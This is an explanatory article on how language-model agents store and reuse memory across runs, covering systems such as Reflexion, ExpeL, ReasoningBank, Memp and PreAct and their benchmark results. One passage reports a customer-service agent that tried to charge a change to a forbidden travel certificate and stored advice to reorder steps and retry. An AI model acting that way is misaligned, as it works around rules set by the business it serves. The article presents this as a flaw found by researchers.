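# Reusable procedural and declarative memory for language-model agents

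## What language-model agents store between runs and how they reuse it

Reusable memory for a language-model agent is text or code that the agent saves during one task and reads in a later one, while the underlying model stays unchanged. A saved item may be a fact about a website, a series of steps that worked, an account of a mistake or a small script. Researchers have built such memories since about 2023. Stored experience often reduces the number of steps an agent needs, but it improves final results less consistently, and agents sometimes fail tasks that they complete with an empty memory.

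### The agent loop

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training and unchanged by ordinary use. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into a model and a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control loop around the model. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs an action, such as a search query. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a step limit. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations on one task is the run record, which most papers call a trajectory.

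At each call, the model can read only the text that fits in its context window. Ai notes in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) that accuracy tends to be highest when the relevant passage is near the beginning or end of the input, and lowest when it is in the middle. When the task ends, the harness clears the window, including the agent's observations and the approaches it tried and abandoned. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of crash a hundred times and still works out the next fix from scratch.

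Without external memory, a language-model agent keeps what training put into its weights, including a good general knowledge of programming, but nothing specific to its earlier runs. Developers could train the model further on its run records, but Gao and colleagues point out that nobody can read knowledge out of the weights, cite it or move it to a different model. A store outside the model has none of these drawbacks. It can be as simple as a folder of text files, it outlasts the session, and a person can open and correct it.

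### Procedural and declarative memory

Research on agent memory borrows much of its vocabulary from cognitive psychology, where procedural memory holds knowledge of how to do things and declarative memory holds facts. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, dates the distinction in his own work to 1976, when he found that his earlier theory of memory covered only the declarative kind. His later theory, ACT-R, which also runs as a computer simulation of human thought, represents facts as small structures called chunks, such as one encoding that 3 + 4 = 7. It represents skills as production rules, which pair a condition with an action. Rules rely on chunks for the facts they need, and a chunk has no effect until a rule retrieves it. In the simulation of column addition, for example, one rule applies when the goal is to work on the tens column. It retrieves an addition fact and sets a subgoal, such as handling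 a carry.

Soar, another long-lived architecture of this type, also keeps procedures in a separate store. In both ACT-R and Soar, a rule's conditions test the contents of working memory, which represents the current situation, and its actions change those contents (Laird, 2022, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*). The procedural unit is a single rule in ACT-R, whereas in Soar it is an operator, a group of rules that propose, evaluate and apply one step. According to *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024), Soar's declarative memory consists of semantic memory for general knowledge about the world and episodic memory for snapshots of the agent's own past.

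The terms "procedural" and "declarative" fit language-model agents only loosely. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which applied them to these agents, places procedural memory in the model's weights and the agent's code. By that definition, a written tip on how to search a database is not procedural. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, instead classify memory by its function. They count a workflow that a system extracts from old runs as a procedural representation because it encodes how to do a task, though they call it a boundary case.

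The distinction between procedural and declarative memory blurs in language-model agents because a rule and a fact are usually two sentences in the same prompt, and the model may follow, ignore or misread either one. In ACT-R and Soar, by contrast, a special mechanism matches and fires rules but not facts. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues observe in *Always-On Agents* (2026) that nothing in a language-model agent prevents a procedural lesson from silently overwriting a fact. The distinction is still useful for describing content because the two kinds need different checks. A single look at a website can settle whether a fact about it still holds, but someone has to run a procedure to find out whether it still works.

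### Kinds of stored content

Agents commonly store six kinds of content in memory. The examples in the table are invented and concern an agent that orders laboratory supplies from several suppliers' websites.

| Kind | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search rule | How to look for something, and when to stop | "If a part number gives no hits, search by maker and size. After three empty searches, ask the person who placed the request." |
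| Craft knowledge | Conventions, settings and tool quirks of a domain | "Put the project code in the reference field, or the accounts office will return the invoice." |
| Failure pattern | An approach that failed, with its conditions | "The payment page timed out and a second submission produced two orders." |
| Environment fact | Something true of the tools or data | "Prices on the glassware site exclude tax." |
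| Workflow | A reusable sequence of steps | "Search, compare three offers, check stock, fill the basket, pay, save the confirmation." |
| Program | Code that carries out a procedure | A script that logs in, downloads the month's invoices and renames them by date |

The environment fact is declarative, and the workflow and the program are procedural. Other entries mix the two. The failure pattern, for example, reports an event but is useful for the advice a reader draws from it. Gao and colleagues add a metacognitive category for knowledge about strategies and their reliability, and observe that much of what agent researchers call memory is metacognitive or procedural rather than factual. The model has to read a workflow and choose each action itself, whereas a computer executes a program, an approach that the Minecraft agent Voyager made well known in 2023. Short texts of any of these kinds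 that a model distils from run records are commonly called lessons.

### Write, store, retrieve, use

A lesson goes through four steps between the run that produces it and the later run that uses it. Gao and colleagues describe a lesson about online checkouts that applies well to the laboratory agent.

*Write.* The agent orders a box of gloves. The payment page times out, the agent submits the order again, and two boxes arrive. The harness then gives the run record, marked as a failure, to a model and asks it to note what future runs should do differently. The mark covers the whole run, so the model has to infer which of many actions caused the trouble. It might blame the supplier and advise against using the site. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces wrong lessons to this kind of guess. If the model guesses correctly, it might write, "After a timeout during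 payment, check the order history before trying again."

The harness saves the lesson as a sentence in a file or database. A careful design also records when the lesson holds, which run it came from and how thoroughly it has been tested. Many systems edit the store as it grows, merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and deleting items that have proved useless.

*Retrieve.* Weeks later the agent has to order pipettes from a different supplier. If the store is small, the harness can put every lesson in the prompt. If it is larger, the harness has to select some. The usual method converts the new task and each stored item into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the items whose numbers are closest to the task's. The result also depends on when the search runs. The request for pipettes does not mention timeouts, so a search at the start of the task may well miss the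 lesson, while a search when the payment page hangs would probably find it. Some agents retrieve once at the beginning, and others retrieve at intervals or when an event triggers a search.

When the page times out, the lesson is now in the model's context window. The model opens the order history, finds the order and stops. It could still have resubmitted the order, because the lesson is only more text.

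Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put the cycle into symbols. A formation operator *F* turns new material φ from a run into candidate memories, an evolution operator *E* fits these into the existing store *M*, and a retrieval operator *R* selects a portion *m* in view of the current observation *o* and the task *Q*:

$$M' = E(F(M, \varphi)), \qquad m = R(M', o, Q), \qquad a = \pi(o, m, Q)$$

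The agent's policy π, which includes the fixed model, then produces the action *a*. Memory affects this action only through *m*, so even an excellent store does not help if retrieval returns the wrong part of it.

### Reflexion and ExpeL

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was one of two systems from that year that set the pattern for much of the later work. It had an agent retry a failed task with written notes on the failure in its prompt. One model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model call uses the score and the record of the run to write a short reflection. The memory usually holds at most three reflections.

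Shinn and colleagues' main test was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In one game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched for the mug first, then went to the wrong desk and tried unsuccessfully to switch on a lamp there. In its reflection, the agent noted where the lamp was and proposed going there first, and its second attempt took only a few moves. Over twelve consecutive trials, the agent with reflections solved 130 of 134 games. An agent that started afresh after each failure, without reflections, stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Shinn and colleagues ended the runs after four trials because the reflections were unhelpful and they saw no sign of improvement.

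A reflection of this kind serves one task. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) aimed for rules that carry over to tasks the agent has never seen. Their agent first collects successes and failures on training tasks, using reflections when it retries. A model then compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or looks for common practice across several successes, and updates a numbered list of rules by adding a rule, editing one, or voting one up or down. A new rule starts with an importance count of two. Edits and upvotes raise the count by one, downvotes lower it by one, and a rule is removed when its count reaches zero. On a new task, the prompt contains the whole list and the run records of the most similar past successes, and the agent gets a single attempt.

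Success rose from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia articles, and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. On HotpotQA, the rules alone gave 36% and the old run records alone gave 31%. On ALFWorld, where success depends on specific sequences of commands, the records alone did better, with 55% against 50% for the rules. Zhao and colleagues also tried using the agent's reflections to help write the rules, but accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 29%, close to the original 28%. They suspect that false statements in the reflections misled the rule writer.

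Later authors disagree about what the two systems store. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) classifies both as episodic memory, while Lee and colleagues discuss both as procedural memory. For interpreting the early results, it matters more that the agents of 2023 had a lot of room to improve. ExpeL's baseline failed 60% of its ALFWorld games. The agent that Lee and colleagues used in 2026 solves about 94% of them without memory, so adding memory can fix at most about 6% of the games and could cause failures in the rest.

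### What a memory can change

Stored experience can change the steps an agent takes, the amount of work it repeats and the final result. These need separate measurements because they often change independently. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a request that called for ten pieces of evidence on several topics. Without memory, the agent ran one generic search and selected tools that covered 20% of the requirements. With lessons from past failures, it ran five narrower searches and reached 80% coverage in ten turns and 16 tool calls. With lessons from past successes, it also reached 80% in 16 calls, but took only five turns. Measuring coverage alone would miss this difference between the two memories. This is a single illustrative task, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

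Repeated work, or redundancy, is any step whose result an earlier step or run has already established. For example, a laboratory agent does redundant work if it reads the same supplier's delivery terms before every order. If it stored those terms, it could skip the reading and still place the same order.

### Gain, Regression and the rerun control

For the final result most studies report average accuracy, which combines two opposite effects. Lee and colleagues separate them. They run the agent three times on each task *i* without memory and take the majority outcome *B<sub>i</sub>*, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then run it with memory and record the outcome *M<sub>i,t</sub>* of each trial *t*:

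$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 1 \mid B_i = 0)$$

$$\text{Regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 0 \mid B_i = 1)$$

Gain is the rate at which memory turns failures into successes, and Regression is the rate at which it does the reverse. In an invented example, an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks without memory and is then tested once with each of two memories. The last row shows a second run without memory.

| | Solved, of the 70 earlier successes | Solved, of the 30 earlier failures | Total | Gain | Regression |
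|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory A | 63 | 9 | 72 | 30% | 10% |
| Memory B | 70 | 2 | 72 | 7% | 0% |
| Rerun without memory | 65 | 5 | 70 | 17% | 7% |

Both memories raise accuracy from 70% to 72%. Memory A fixes nine failures but breaks seven of the 70 tasks the agent already completed, while memory B changes almost no outcomes. This difference matters to someone who relies on the agent for those 70 tasks.

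Whether a memory improves accuracy depends on the agent's baseline as well as on Gain and Regression. If the agent solves a share *p* of the tasks without memory, its accuracy with memory is *p*(1 − Regression) + (1 − *p*) × Gain. Accuracy improves only when Gain is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times Regression. That multiple is about 2.3 at a baseline of 70% and nearly 16 at 94%, so a memory that helped a weak agent can lower a strong agent's score even if Gain and Regression stay the same.

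The last row of the table is a rerun control, which measures how much an agent's outcomes change by chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and one different word early in a run can change what the agent does afterward. A task that the agent solves four times in five will most often count as solved in the reference runs, but will fail one time in five on any later run, with or without memory. For the control, the experimenter runs the agent again without memory and scores the new outcomes against the same reference *B<sub>i</sub>*. In the example, chance alone produces a Gain of 17% and a Regression of 7%, which leaves about 13 points of memory A's Gain and about 3 points of its Regression attributable to the memory. With memory B, the agent repairs fewer failures than in the rerun and has no regressions, so the memory's main effect is to make the agent repeat its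 earlier outcomes.

Real experiments show chance effects of a similar size. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, ran one agent four times without memory on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. It fixed between 71.8% and 75.0% of them, a spread of 16 bugs. These totals understate the variation, because a bug fixed only in one run offsets a bug fixed only in another. The problem is worst in experiments that begin from failures. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) follows 181 failed repairs of Python bugs through retries under five conditions. In every condition, including a plain retry with no memory of the failure, between 30% and 40% of the retries succeeded. Without the plain retry for comparison, the measured benefit of memory would have included many repairs that a second attempt achieves anyway.

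*MemDev-Bench* (2026) applies a stricter test to decide whether memory caused an individual failure. It considers only the 76 coding tasks that an agent solved in all three fresh runs without memory, and it attributes a later failure to memory only if manual inspection shows that the memory shaped the faulty decision or edit. The inspection is needed because an agent that solves a task 80% of the time would succeed in all three runs about half the time, so a later failure may have nothing to do with memory.

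## Strategies distilled from web tasks: ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory

Different requests on the same website often share steps. Ordering cat food and ordering a lamp both begin with a product search. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract such shared steps from completed runs and adds them to the agent's prompt for later tasks. ReasoningBank, which a team from Google Cloud and two universities published a year later, stores general advice instead of action sequences and also learns from failed runs. Without outside feedback, both systems rely on a model's judgement of whether a run succeeded, and that judgement is often wrong.

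### Agent Workflow Memory

A workflow in this system has a short description of its purpose and a series of steps. Each step combines a description of the page, the reasoning behind the action and the action itself. Wang and colleagues instruct the model to look for sequences of at least two actions that recur across tasks, and to replace specific values with variable names, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". One workflow from a travel site, in simplified form, enters the cities for a flight:

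1. Click the field for the departure airport.
2. Type {your-origin-city}.
3. Click {best-popup-option}.
4. Do the same for the destination.

If annotated example runs exist for a website, the model can write all the workflows before testing begins. Otherwise the agent starts with no workflows and works through the test tasks in order. After each task, a model judges whether the run succeeded. The model turns only the runs judged successful into workflows, which stay in the prompt for later tasks on that site. New workflows can build on old ones. On a map site, for example, a workflow for finding a place by name became the first part of a longer one for getting the place's zip code.

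WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map, with programs that check the outcome. GPT-4 with workflow memory solved 35.5% of them. The best earlier agent without human-written knowledge of the sites had solved 23.5%, and an agent with 14 workflows written by experts had solved 33.0%. A version of the earlier agent that saw pages in the same format as the workflow-memory agent solved 15.0%. It took 7.9 steps per task, while the workflow-memory agent took 5.9. Because many WebArena tasks share a template, Wang and colleagues also tested one task per template. Workflow memory still led, 33.2% to 20.5%.

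Abstracting runs into workflows contributed little to the WebArena result. When Wang and colleagues replaced the workflows written by the model with full successful runs, after a simple program had removed duplicates and invalid actions, the agent solved about as many tasks (35.6%) but needed slightly more steps.

Abstraction helped a little more on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks in which the agent predicts one action at a time. The agent got 43.4% of steps right when given full runs and 45.1% when given abstract workflows, compared with 36.2% for an earlier agent without workflows. The share of tasks with every step correct rose only from 2.0% to 4.8%. The agent with workflows chose the right page element more often but scored slightly lower on the action it chose for that element. Wang and colleagues suspect that workflows sometimes lead the agent to choose actions that do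 not fit the current page.

### How ReasoningBank writes and retrieves lessons

A memory item in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The system produces and reuses these items in five steps.

1. *Judge the run.* The model that powers the agent also acts as its judge. It receives the request, the run record, the final state of the page and the agent's answer, and outputs "success" or "failure". Its instructions distinguish between finding information, reaching a page and changing content. For information requests, the judge also has to check whether the agent did enough to support its answer.
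2. *Extract lessons.* After a success, the model explains why the approach worked and summarises strategies that could transfer. After a failure, it looks for the cause and writes preventive advice. A run yields at most three items, and the model is under instructions to leave out specific websites and queries.
3. *Add them to the store.* The harness appends the new items to a file, next to the request and the original run record. It does not merge, correct or delete anything.
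4. *Retrieve.* The harness compares embeddings, numerical representations of meaning, to find the *k* past requests most similar to the new one. The default is *k* = 1, so the agent usually receives the one to three items from a single earlier run.
5. *Use.* The items go into the agent's system prompt, with an instruction to discuss at each step whether to use them.

Retrieving memory items from more than one past run lowered the success rate. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0% without memory and 49.7% with items from one run, but 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4% with items from two, three and four runs.

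### One lesson from run to reuse

In one of Ouyang and colleagues' examples, a customer asked for the date of their first purchase in an online shop. The agent without memory looked at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the most recent date. With ReasoningBank, the agent went through the full order history and found the correct date.

A lesson of this kind could arise as follows; the earlier run and the wording of the item are invented. A customer asks how many orders they placed in 2022. The agent counts two in the "Recent Orders" table and answers "two". The judge notices that the agent never opened the full history and marks the run as a failure. The model then writes:

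| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Check the complete history |
| Description | Summary tables may show only part of a user's records. |
| Content | For questions about totals, first events or date ranges, open the full list and go through every page before answering. |

The question about the first purchase has an embedding close to that of the earlier request, so the system adds the item to the prompt. The agent sees the "Recent Orders" table, recognises it as a summary and follows the link to the full list. The item contains no link names or button numbers, so the agent still has to work out what to click. A workflow would have recorded the clicks, but only a run that the judge accepted could have produced one.

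### Results on web and coding tasks

Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site because of technical problems. Each agent started with an empty memory. They compared ReasoningBank with Agent Workflow Memory and with Synapse, a system that puts full run records in the prompt. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

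| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% (9.7) | 46.7% (8.8) | 41.7% (8.0) |
| Synapse | 42.1% (9.2) | 47.7% (8.5) | 42.6% (7.9) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.1% (9.0) | 47.6% (8.7) | 40.8% (8.9) |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8% (8.3) | 53.9% (7.4) | 46.3% (7.3) |
| ReasoningBank, five attempts per task | 51.8% (7.9) | 56.3% (7.1) | 48.8% (7.2) |

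Workflows help much less here than they did in 2024, and they make Claude's results worse. Newer models may already be able to carry out the routines that helped GPT-4 without being given them. The test also changed Agent Workflow Memory, which originally kept a website's whole collection of workflows in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues gave every memory system ReasoningBank's retrieval instead, to isolate the effect of what each memory contains.

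ReasoningBank outperforms no memory with all three models, by 8.3 points with Flash and by 4.6 to 7.2 points with the two models that perform better without memory. Its results on tasks that span several websites, which Ouyang and colleagues present as evidence of transfer, are less informative because there are only 29 such tasks. Flash solved three of them without memory and four with it.

On SWE-bench Verified, ReasoningBank raised the share of bugs fixed from 34.2% to 38.8% with Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Pro. The gain with Pro is 17 bugs, which is about how much results varied between runs without memory in Xu and colleagues' work, so chance could account for much of it.

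The savings in steps came mostly from successful runs. On the shopping tasks, successful runs took 4.7 steps on average with ReasoningBank and 6.8 without, while failed runs took 7.3 and 8.7. These averages cover different sets of tasks, because the two agents did not succeed on the same ones. In one example, the agents were asked for the cheapest top-rated men's shoes with at least five reviews. The agent without memory took 29 steps, many of them to look for the "Men" filter, while the agent with a stored lesson about category filters took 10. Judging runs and writing lessons also uses tokens, the units of text that models process. In total, ReasoningBank used about 4% more tokens per task than the agent without memory.

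ReasoningBank helped less in an outside test. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, adapted it to τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They built the memory on half of the tasks, froze it and tested on the other half. The average success rate rose from 76.4% to 77.9%. The baseline was far higher than on WebArena, so there was less room for improvement.

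### Failed runs and repeated attempts

To measure what failed runs contribute, Ouyang and colleagues tested a version of ReasoningBank that learns only from successful ones. On the 187 shopping tasks, Flash solved 46.5% with this version and 49.7% with the full one. Most of the improvement over the 39.0% baseline therefore comes from successful runs, and the failures add about six tasks. Adding failed runs to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. The workflow format has no way to mark a sequence as one that doesn't work, so the agent may copy a failed sequence.

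It is also hard to tell from a single run which actions mattered. In a variant called MaTTS (memory-aware test-time scaling), the agent attempts each task several times. The model then compares the attempts, looking for choices that the successful ones share and the failed ones lack, and writes up to five lessons. In another form of MaTTS, the agent rechecks a single run repeatedly, and the model uses the resulting notes and corrections to write lessons.

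With five separate attempts per shopping task, a randomly chosen attempt succeeded 53.0% of the time, up from 49.7%. Because the attempt is chosen at random, the agent gets no credit for having five chances, so this figure measures the effect of the better lessons. When a model picked the best of the five attempts, success reached 55.1%, compared with 52.4% when the model wrote lessons from each attempt separately and 42.2% when the agent had no memory. Comparing attempts therefore improves results beyond the effect of the extra computation, but the agent has to do every task five times.

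### Scripts and full run records in Memp

ReasoningBank discards the details of a run when it writes a lesson. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Memp*, measured what such details are worth. They took correct runs from training tasks and gave the agent either the full step-by-step record of a similar task, a general script that a model had written from it, or both. The tests were the household game ALFWorld and TravelPlanner, in which the agent has to plan a trip. TravelPlanner scores plans separately for common sense and for hard constraints, such as the traveller's budget. GPT-4o obtained these results:

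| Memory | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld steps | TravelPlanner, common sense | TravelPlanner, hard constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 23.8 | 71.9 | 12.9 |
| Script | 56.4% | 18.5 | 72.1 | 5.5 |
| Full record | 74.3% | 16.5 | 76.0 | 8.3 |
| Both | 77.9% | 15.0 | 79.9 | 9.8 |

As in the ExpeL experiments, full records beat abstract rules on ALFWorld. On TravelPlanner, every kind of memory made GPT-4o faster but worse at meeting hard constraints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also lost points on these constraints, while Qwen2.5-72B gained with full records. The losses may occur because the agent reuses choices from old plans, which were made to fit another traveller's limits.

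Fang and colleagues also compared three rules for updating the store. The simplest adds every new run, as ReasoningBank does, and a stricter one adds only successes. The third revises an item in place when the agent retrieves it and then fails. The third rule gave the best results by the final group of tasks, with 14 fewer steps than the second-best rule.

Procedures stored by one model can also help another. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o's memory raised the completion rate of the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B by 5% and reduced its steps per task by 1.6. An organisation could therefore build a memory with a strong model and use it with a cheaper one. However, these experiments used the benchmarks' own scores to determine success, and most real tasks have no such score.

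### Recoveries and inefficient successes

A label of success or failure hides what happened during the run. An agent may succeed after correcting a mistake, or succeed by a needlessly long route. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, a team at IBM, extract separate kinds of advice from such runs:

| Kind of tip | Source | Example from online shopping |
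|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A clean success | Check the cart, address and payment method before starting the checkout. |
| Recovery | An error that the agent corrected | If checkout fails for lack of a payment method, add one before retrying. |
| Optimization | A success with wasted steps | Empty the cart with one command instead of removing items one by one. |

A model writes each tip by tracing the outcome back through the agent's reasoning to the decision that caused it, which may be many steps earlier. The tip includes concrete steps, when to use them, and a reference to the source run. The system can also split a run into subtasks, such as logging in or downloading a list, and write tips for each, so a tip about logging in to a music service may help with a payment app. Unlike ReasoningBank, the system groups similar tips and merges them. If two tips conflict, the one from a successful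 run takes precedence.

The IBM team tested GPT-4.1 on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by calling the programming interfaces of simulated apps. Each scenario typically has three task variants and counts as complete only if the agent solves them all. On new tasks, subtask tips that a model selected for relevance raised the share of solved tasks from 69.6% to 73.2% and the share of completed scenarios from 50.0% to 64.3%. For the hardest scenarios, completion rose from 19.1% to 47.6%, or from four to ten out of 21. The agent solved only a few more tasks, but its remaining failures were spread over fewer scenarios.

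The choice of tips affected the result. When the harness retrieved tips by embedding similarity from at most three earlier tasks, the agent solved 66.7% of the tasks, fewer than without memory. Tips also lowered the agent's score on easy training tasks from 100% to 94.4%, even though the tips came partly from those tasks.

### When an agent misjudges its own success

A wrong label changes what the model writes. If the judge had accepted the answer "two" in the online shop example, the model would have explained why the approach worked, and might have stored the advice that the "Recent Orders" table answers questions about past purchases. An agent that followed this advice when asked about the first purchase would have given the wrong date.

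Ouyang and colleagues found that their judge labeled 72.7% of the shopping runs correctly. To see how much its errors matter, they replaced it with simulated judges of different accuracy, which they made by flipping a random share of the true labels. Success rates were highest with the true labels and similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that ReasoningBank is robust to noise in the labels.

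Random flips are a mild kind of error, though, because they affect successes and failures equally and do not depend on the mistake in the run. Real judges err more in one direction. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) cites evidence that model judges often accept failed web runs. A model that misunderstands a request is also likely to misunderstand it again when grading the result, so the same wrong advice can enter the store many times.

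Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured this leniency on factual questions. Three models accepted between 31% and 54% of their own wrong answers. The team then studied an agent that writes database queries for the BIRD benchmark and sees its four most similar past attempts, with its own grades attached. The agent's errors feed back into its memory, which Asadolahi and colleagues describe with two equations:

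$$p = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}, \qquad e = e_0 + \kappa p$$

Here *p* is the share of wrong attempts among those the agent has graded as correct, and *e* is its error rate on new tasks. The grader accepts wrong attempts with probability ℓ and correct ones with probability *s*. The error rate with a clean memory is *e*<sub>0</sub>, and κ measures how strongly wrong memories raise it. From the agent's runs, the team estimated *e*<sub>0</sub> = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and *s* = 0.90. If wrong memories did not raise the error rate (κ = 0), lenient grading alone would make 28% of the trusted memories wrong. With the estimated κ, the equations give 45%, close to the 42% the team observed.

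Even with this contaminated memory, the agent answered slightly more questions correctly (54.0%) than it did without memory (52.4%). Accuracy rose to 56.9% when the harness withdrew trust from attempts with visible signs of error, such as a query that crashed, returned nothing or filtered on a name absent from the question. These checks use evidence from outside the model's own judgement. In the store of factual answers, such evidence helped much more than a second model's opinion. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised the correlation between grades and truth from 0.22 to 0.32, while a check against retrieved documents raised it to 0.81. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that self-graded memory helps on tasks where an answer that looks right usually is right, and they do not dispute ReasoningBank's gains.

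Zhu and colleagues checked ReasoningBank's lessons for ones that recommend or excuse an error in the original run. In one illustration, a customer-service agent tries to charge a reservation change to a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and retry. On a set of retail tasks with at least one failed run each, human annotators found this problem in 16% of ReasoningBank's items, and in 11% when the model compared several attempts. The shares would probably be lower on tasks without failures.

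The team then selected new tasks for which the harness retrieved one of these faulty lessons, and ran each under three conditions. The agent succeeded in 40% of 60 runs with the faulty lesson, 55% with the lesson removed and 65% with a corrected version. So at least some faulty lessons change what the agent does. Other researchers have tested this by deliberately corrupting ReasoningBank's items. To filter out faulty lessons, Zhu and colleagues have two different models attempt each task, a third write the lessons and the first two vote on them. Keeping only unanimously approved lessons reduced the share of faulty ones to 5%, but the vote also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

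A correct label does not guarantee a good lesson either. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) points out that some runs succeed by accident, and a model may learn a strategy from them that had nothing to do with the result. Lessons can also be too broad. In the experiments in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), many lessons helped with tasks like the original but harmed tasks that only looked similar, and vague lessons did the most damage. ReasoningBank's instruction to leave out specific websites and queries makes lessons easier to transfer, but it may remove the conditions under which they hold.

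Deleting a bad lesson may not undo its effects, because it may already have shaped other runs, and a model may have derived new lessons from those runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that these run records and new lessons remain after the original is deleted. ReasoningBank keeps the original too, because it only adds to its store.

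## Programs saved and run again: PreAct and Continual-ARC

Keeping a bad memory out of an agent's store is easier than undoing its effects later. Written advice is hard to test in advance, but a computer can run a saved program and check the result. PreAct, a system for agents that operate ordinary software, stores a program only after such a test. On Continual-ARC, a benchmark of puzzles that return with new inputs, agents gained far more from stored programs than from stored text, but only on tasks they had met before.

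### Voyager's library of code

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play the computer game Minecraft by writing short programs. One model call proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and another writes a function for it. The harness runs the function in the game and returns error messages and progress reports, for example that two planks are missing. Another call, the critic, judges whether the agent has completed the task. If it hasn't, the model revises the code, for up to four rounds.

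The harness stores each function that the critic accepts, along with an embedding of a short description. For a new task, it retrieves the five functions with the closest descriptions and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4 can then build a new function out of old ones.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the finished library in a new world on four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed about 19 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library it succeeded in 11 and needed about 30, so the library mainly saved time. Without the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item during exploration. But the critic also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

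### How PreAct turns a run into a program

Voyager still calls GPT-4 to write code for every task. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) runs the steps of a repeated task without calling a model. The system works with computer-use agents, which read the screen and choose each click or keystroke. After an agent first solves a task, a model converts the record of the run into a state machine, a program in which each state has a check on the screen and each transition has an action. The model also turns the values the agent typed into parameters.

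One such program came from a run in which an Android agent added a contact named Emilia Gonzalez. In simplified form, it works as follows:

| Check on the screen | Action if the check passes |
|---|---|
| The button for a new contact is visible | Tap it |
| The "First name" field is visible | Type {first_name} |
| The "Last name" field is visible | Type {last_name} |
| The "Phone" field is visible | Type {phone_number} |
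| The phone type "Mobile" is visible | Tap it |
| The "Save" button is visible | Tap it and finish |

When a new request arrives, a model reads the descriptions of the stored programs and picks one, or none. The harness fills in the new values and runs the program without further model calls. If an unexpected dialog covers the form, the next check fails and the harness has the full agent continue from the current screen, whereas a recorded macro would keep clicking. If the agent then completes the task, a model turns the new run into a program that can replace the old one.

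The checks can detect a wrong screen but not every wrong result. In the contacts program, the check after typing the first name only looks for the "Last name" field, which is visible whether or not the typing worked. Li recorded a contacts program that completed every step and pressed "Save" but did not create a contact. An agent that stored this program would repeat the failure every time it ran the program again.

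### The test before storage

To keep such programs out, PreAct runs each new one again before storing it:

1. The harness resets the phone, desktop or website to its state at the start of the task.
2. It runs the program from beginning to end.
3. The benchmark's own evaluator checks whether the task is complete.
4. The harness stores the program only if it finished without an error and the evaluator reports success.

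The evaluator catches programs like the one that saved no contact. Requiring the program to finish without an error catches a rarer problem, in which the program's actions have no effect, but the environment still contains the result of an earlier step.

Li measured this test's effect using small sets of tasks from three benchmarks: AndroidWorld for phones, OSWorld for desktops and WebArena for websites. The agent went through each set once with an empty store and again with the programs saved from the first run. The table gives the average number of tasks solved over four or five repetitions.

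| Platform | Tasks | With the test, first and second run | Without the test, first and second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15 | 9.8, then 11.0 | 11.0, then 9.6 |
| OSWorld | 6 | 5.0, then 5.2 | 5.2, then 2.8 |
| WebArena | 12 | 6.0, then 2.0 | 5.75, then 0 |

Without the test, the agent did worse on its second run of the same tasks than on its first. The change from first to second run was better with the test in 13 of 14 paired repetitions, and equal in the other. It is less clear that PreAct makes an agent more successful than one without memory. On AndroidWorld the gain was 1.2 tasks, but the two sets of first runs, which all began with an empty store, also differed by 1.2 tasks. Li did not include a second run without memory on this platform.

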